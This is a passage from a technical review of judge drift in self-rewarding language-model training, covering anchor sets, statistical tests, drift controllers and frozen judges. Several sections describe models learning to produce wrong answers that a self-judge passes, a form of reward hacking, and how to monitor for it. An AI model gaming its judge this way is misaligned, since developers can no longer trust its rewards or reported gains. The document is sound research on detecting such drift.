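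Crosscoders can also give false alarms. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) warns that many features flagged as specific to one model represent concepts both models share. It proposes modelling the difference between the two models' computations directly, so that every feature reflects a change from fine-tuning. None of these comparisons covered judging. To use them to measure drift, a developer would compare the first and latest judges on the same judging prompts, then steer along any new feature to see whether doing so changed the verdicts.

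### An experiment on a self-rewarding run

Zhou's mathematics experiment would be a good starting point because the pass rate rose sharply and an answer key was available. Researchers would train Qwen3-4B with its current version as the judge, with the first judge frozen, and with rewards from the answer key, saving every checkpoint. If the model stopped tracking correctness only when its current version was the judge, self-judging would be the likely cause. If this happened in all three kinds of run, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as the training method.

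The anchor set could have 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, half from the first version of the model and half from the last, with correct and wrong answers matched for length. Scoring the two halves separately would show whether the judge had trouble only with the newer style. At an AUC of 0.85, the margin of error on the full set would be about 0.024. Each checkpoint would need old and refitted probes, the log-odds of a pass, its verdicts and a steering test. A fall in the refitted probe's accuracy would suggest that the judge had become worse at detecting errors. If that accuracy held steady but steering along the correctness direction had a shrinking effect, the judge would probably be giving correctness less weight.

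Each kind of run would need at least five random seeds, since two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no inflation. The runs should also continue until the pass rate has clearly risen. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that some models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models. An old probe would pass a test on such models simply because their activations had barely changed.

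The same checkpoints could show whether a judge follows instructions about what to ignore. In one of their judging prompts, Zhou and colleagues instruct the model not to let the length of the answers influence its evaluation. Researchers could remove the length direction from each checkpoint and measure how many verdicts change. This would show whether length still influenced the judge and whether its influence grew from round to round.

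## How can a training run track its judge and respond to drift?

Most tests for drift need material that a training run would normally throw away. *DRACO* could measure how its model would have judged at each stage only because the model's checkpoints and the exact text of every judging request had been saved. A developer who wants to track a self-rewarding model's judge therefore has to plan to save this material before the first round.

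### What to save and what to keep secret

After each round, the developer should save the checkpoint, the prompts and answers, the full judging requests, the sampling settings, every individual verdict and any failed calls. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for judges of multi-episode drama, counts a missing or failed call as an error, so the number of items stays fixed. If a developer dropped failed calls instead, a judge that increasingly wrote unreadable verdicts on hard items could seem to become more accurate.

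The anchor items and close copies of their prompts must stay out of training. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) grouped similar prompts and rubrics into clusters and assigned each whole cluster to either training or evaluation.

Information can also leak through the developer's decisions. Choosing a checkpoint because it does well on the anchor set favours checkpoints that happen to suit those items. It is safer to split the set in two, use one part every round, and leave the other unused until an alarm is triggered or the run ends.

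Judging requests should not reveal which version wrote an answer. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of judges that use checklists, gives answers uninformative labels and never puts two versions of the same output in one batch.

### Routine checks and follow-up checks

| Check | When to run it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| First judge scores the anchor set twice | Once, at the start | How much verdicts vary by chance |
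| Current judge scores the anchor set | Every round | Changes in false passes, false fails, average score, ties and ranking |
| First judge scores a sample of current answers | Every round | Whether the answers have changed, by the first judge's standard |
| Hidden answer key marks current answers | Every round, if a program can do it | Wrong answers that the judge now passes |
| Full cross-scoring table | After an alarm | When the judge changed, and for which answers |
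| People label recent answers | After an alarm | Whether the change did harm |
| Criterion weights, edited pairs and probes | After an alarm | Which criteria are involved |

The right response depends on what changed. If the current judge passes more of the bad anchor answers than the first judge did, returning to an earlier judge may help. If the judge's anchor results are steady but more of the answers it passes are wrong according to the answer key, the model has probably learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. An earlier judge may accept them too, as Zhou's frozen judge did. In that case, it is more promising to change how the judge works, for example by making it commit to its own answer first.

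### How many items a check needs

Two choices determine the size of a test. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Having 80% power means detecting a real change of a given size 80% of the time. If each version of the judge scores a separate random sample, the number of items needed per version is about

n = 7.84 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

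where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% level and the 80% power.

The false-pass rate is easier to track than accuracy because it changed much more. In *DRACO*, it rose from about 22% to 35%, and detecting a rise that large takes about 185 items per version. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 79% to 82%, about the gain Yuan and colleagues reported, takes about 2,700 pairs per version, more than five times as many as they probably had.

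Only items that should fail count towards the 185. If half the anchor set should fail, the set needs 370 items. If a developer drew items at random from late in *DRACO*'s run, when GPT-5.4 failed 23.8% of criteria, the set would need about 780. *DramaGrow* deliberately balances one of its tests, with 35 items that should pass and 35 that should fail. With separate samples of 35 should-fail items, the false-pass rate would have to rise from 22% to about 53% for the test to have 80% power to detect the change.

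Having both versions score the same items usually reduces the number needed, because the mistakes they share cancel out. If s is the share of items on which one version is right and the other wrong, and d is the net change in the rate, the number is about

n = 7.84 · s / d²

For the three-point gain in accuracy, this gives about 870 items if s is 10% and about 440 if s is 5%. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, s would be about 31% and the test would again need about 2,700 items. Successive versions of one model tend to share many mistakes, so the test usually needs fewer items than that. For the rise in false passes, about 93 items would be enough if 20% of the verdicts changed.

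*Rubrics Carry the Standard* analyses paired verdicts with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the verdicts that changed. If the judge is just as lenient as before, each change is equally likely to go either way. Suppose 20 verdicts on bad answers change, 16 from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 1.2% of the time.

These calculations treat the items as independent, but 185 answers to 50 prompts provide less information than 185 answers to separate prompts. A developer can allow for this by resampling prompts together with all their answers when estimating the margin of error.

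### False alarms from repeated checks

If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same anchor items makes the tests less independent, which lowers this chance somewhat, but testing several measures each round raises it again.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 20 tests, each would use a level of 0.25% and need about 350 items instead of 185. Another is to treat the first alarm as provisional and repeat the test on the sealed items. If nothing has changed, both tests would give a false alarm at most once in 400 rounds. However, this would miss more real drift, because two tests with 80% power would both detect a real change only 64% of the time. A larger sealed set would reduce the number of missed changes.

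### A monitor that chose when to stop

Liu and colleagues used a small human-checked set to decide when to stop training a judge on its own assessments. Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, applies a rubric to an answer. A copy of the same model, which the researchers update at every step, then checks that judgment and scores it from 0 to 4, and this score is the reward. Every ten steps, they tested both roles on 100 prompts held out from training.

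| | Start | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on selected hard rules | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Checker gave exactly the right score | 21.5% | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Judge's accuracy on all rules for the same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Judge's accuracy on a medical test | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |

Accuracy on the hard rules kept rising after the judge had begun to do worse elsewhere. The researchers therefore combined that accuracy, A, with the checker's average error, e, which they scaled to run from 0 to 1:

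V = ( A + 2(1 − e) ) / 3

V was highest near step 130, when the judge beat its starting results on all four outside tests. Choosing the checkpoint by A alone would have selected step 180, when the judge beat its starting results on only two of those tests. On a smaller Gemma model, choosing by V and choosing by A alone selected the same step.

V alone provides weaker evidence than the chosen checkpoint's results suggest. It fell from about 0.74 at step 130 to 0.70 at step 200, which is still within the 95% interval for step 130 (0.685 to 0.797). A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise. The declines on other tests do make a real deterioration likely. In an ordinary self-rewarding run, the judge supplies the reward, so its errors on the model's current answers would matter most.

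The same study describes a rising pass rate, the share of "yes" verdicts, as a warning sign. When the checker used the same yes-or-no format as the judge, the pass rate rose from 73% to 79% and the reward from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 73%. After the researchers switched the checker to a single score, reward and accuracy rose together. A developer can track the pass rate with no extra computation and check the anchor set early if the rate jumps.

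### Replacing old anchor items

An anchor set gradually stops resembling the model's answers, but switching to new items can look like drift. Suppose the current judge passes 30% of the bad answers in the old set and 38% of those in a new one. Switching sets between rounds would then raise the measured pass rate by eight percentage points even if the judge had stayed the same.

To avoid this, the current judge and the first judge should both score both sets in the same round:

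| | Old bad answers passed | New bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 22% | 31% |
| Current judge | 30% | 38% |
| Change | 8 points | 7 points |

The new items are harder to judge, but the judge has changed by about the same amount on both sets. Later rounds can use the new set, with 31% as the baseline. If the change had been 8 points on the old items and 20 on the new ones, the judge would have become much more lenient towards newer kinds of answers, and testing only on the old set would have missed most of the problem.

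Having the first judge score every new item would be more reliable than subtracting the eight-point difference from all later results. With 200 bad answers in each set, that difference has a margin of error of about nine points, and each further replacement would add more error. Replacing only part of the set at a time keeps some items in common between neighbouring rounds.

### Correcting drift automatically

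A run can also adjust itself, as CREAM does by softening its training labels when successive versions of the model disagree. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a controller that acts when a drift statistic crosses a threshold. The controller monitors a separate, frozen preference model, not a judge in training.

The preference model compares answers on three learned dimensions, which correspond roughly to qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. For each prompt, the language model writes eight answers, and the researchers measure how much their scores vary on each dimension. If αᵢ(t) is dimension i's share of the total variance at step t, the drift is

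D(t) = Σ αᵢ(t) · log[ αᵢ(t) / αᵢ(0) ]

D is zero when the shares match those at the start. If the three shares were equal at first and became 60%, 20% and 20%, D would be about 0.15. At 65%, 17.5% and 17.5%, it would be about 0.21, just above the threshold of 0.2. The controller would then multiply the first dimension's weight in the reward by about 0.62 and the other two by about 1.19. It would also multiply the penalty for moving away from the reference model by 1.5. Once D falls below the threshold, both adjustments gradually fade.

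The researchers trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with preference models of two sizes. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
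| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

By the fifth epoch, the controller had added 10.9 points with the smaller preference model and 8.7 with the larger one. In the second epoch, however, the run with the larger model did about two points better without it. A low threshold also did harm. With the larger model, the win rate after three epochs was 56.5% at a threshold of 0.2 but 52.4% at 0.05, slightly below the 52.8% without a controller. Umer and colleagues explain that some concentration on one dimension is legitimate because some prompts call for one quality more than others.

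The statistic may not have given early warning. With the larger preference model and no controller, D was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, although the win rate had already fallen by three points. D may have crossed 0.2 briefly during training, but the paper reports values only at the end of each epoch.

The same method would be hard to apply to a self-rewarding judge, because a change in the judge can change the variance shares even when the answers stay the same. Umer and colleagues say that updating their preference model would invalidate the baseline. A frozen copy of the first judge that scores each criterion separately could provide a stable baseline, but it would track changes in the answers. Tracking changes in the judge would require the current judge to score a fixed set of answers. Neither approach would detect a uniform rise in leniency, because adding the same amount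 to every score leaves the variances unchanged.

### Judging with a frozen copy of the starting model

The simplest way to stop judge drift is to stop updating the judge. Wu, Shi and colleagues did this in *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The model attempts each geometry problem eight times, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores every attempt for correctness, reasoning and use of the diagram. An attempt's reward is mainly the share of the eight attempts that reached the same answer. With the paper's settings, the judge's score multiplies this reward by between about 0.94 and 1.03.

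After training on one set of problems, average accuracy on five tests of visual mathematics rose from 34.6% to 37.9%. Majority voting reached 35.4%, and training with correct answers reached 37.7%. The judge seems to have mattered despite its small influence. On two of the tests, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points when the reward was based on agreement alone, and by 4.3 points when it also included the judge's scores.

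When the frozen judge's scores were the only reward, training became unstable and the answers grew noticeably longer. The combined method also failed when most attempts shared a wrong answer that the judge rated highly, since training then reinforced the mistake. Wu and colleagues did not test a judge that was updated during training, so their results show that a frozen copy can be useful but not that it is better than an updated one.

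### What freezing costs

A frozen judge cannot learn to recognize improvements beyond its ability. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a judge should eventually raise its standards. In J-Zero, Chu and colleagues found that the model levelled off sooner with a frozen judge than with one that kept training. But they did not train the judge on its own scores, so the result is evidence for giving a judge new information, not for letting it drift.

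Freezing the checker in *RecurSE* had mixed effects. At the end of training, the judge's accuracy on the hard rules was 61.3% with a frozen checker and 75.9% with one that kept being updated, but its summary scores correlated better with human ratings (0.454 against 0.345). At the selected checkpoints, the 9-billion-parameter judge trained with a frozen 27-billion-parameter checker came close to the one trained with the updated checker on the hard rules (73.1% against 73.7%). It did better on summaries (0.471 against 0.441) but worse on the medical test (79.8% against 85.9%). A capable frozen checker may therefore work better than a weak one that keeps learning, depending on the task.

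Updating a judge can also improve some verdicts and worsen others. *JET* (2026), a method for improving agent programs, revises the judge's program and compares the revised judge with a fixed-rubric judge on the same attempts. The revised judge's errors in predicting rewards were about 24% smaller on partly completed tasks, but the fixed judge was more accurate on complete failures. An anchor set should include both kinds of attempt, because an average could hide this trade-off.

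A developer can update the judge slowly or selectively instead of freezing it or updating it every time. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, uses a frozen judge because a changing reward gives the model a moving target. For future work, it suggests alternating updates or a judge whose weights follow a slow average of the model's weights. In Sarr's toy simulation, updating the judge once every ten writer updates worked better than freezing it or updating it every time. A developer could also test each proposed judge on the anchor set and adopt it only if its false-pass rate had not risen. Repeated selection would gradually fit the judges to the working set, so the developer would need to check the adopted judges on the sealed items.

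### Taking rejected answers from the initial model

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses another way that self-rewarding training can stall. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too and become more like its best ones. In a plain self-rewarding run with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini scored both answers in each training pair, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold. DPO trains the model on the difference between the two answers, so the model learns little when they are nearly identical.

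In their method, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one, which keeps old, weak answers in the training data. The researchers train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and have it write seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above its own best, that answer replaces it as the preferred one. They then train the current model on the revised pairs.

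Two rounds of this method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of the plain loop, which used similar computation. When the method took rejected answers from the initial model but didn't use a future model, the win rate reached 25.7% after four rounds, so the initial model's answers account for most of the improvement.

The current model still does all the judging, so this method does not stop judge drift. It may make drift less damaging, since even a poor judge can often tell a strong new answer from a weak old one. But if the judge has begun to favour the model's newer style, pairing new answers with old ones could strengthen that preference. Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect. A developer could test for it by having the first and current judges compare old and new answers of equal quality and similar length.
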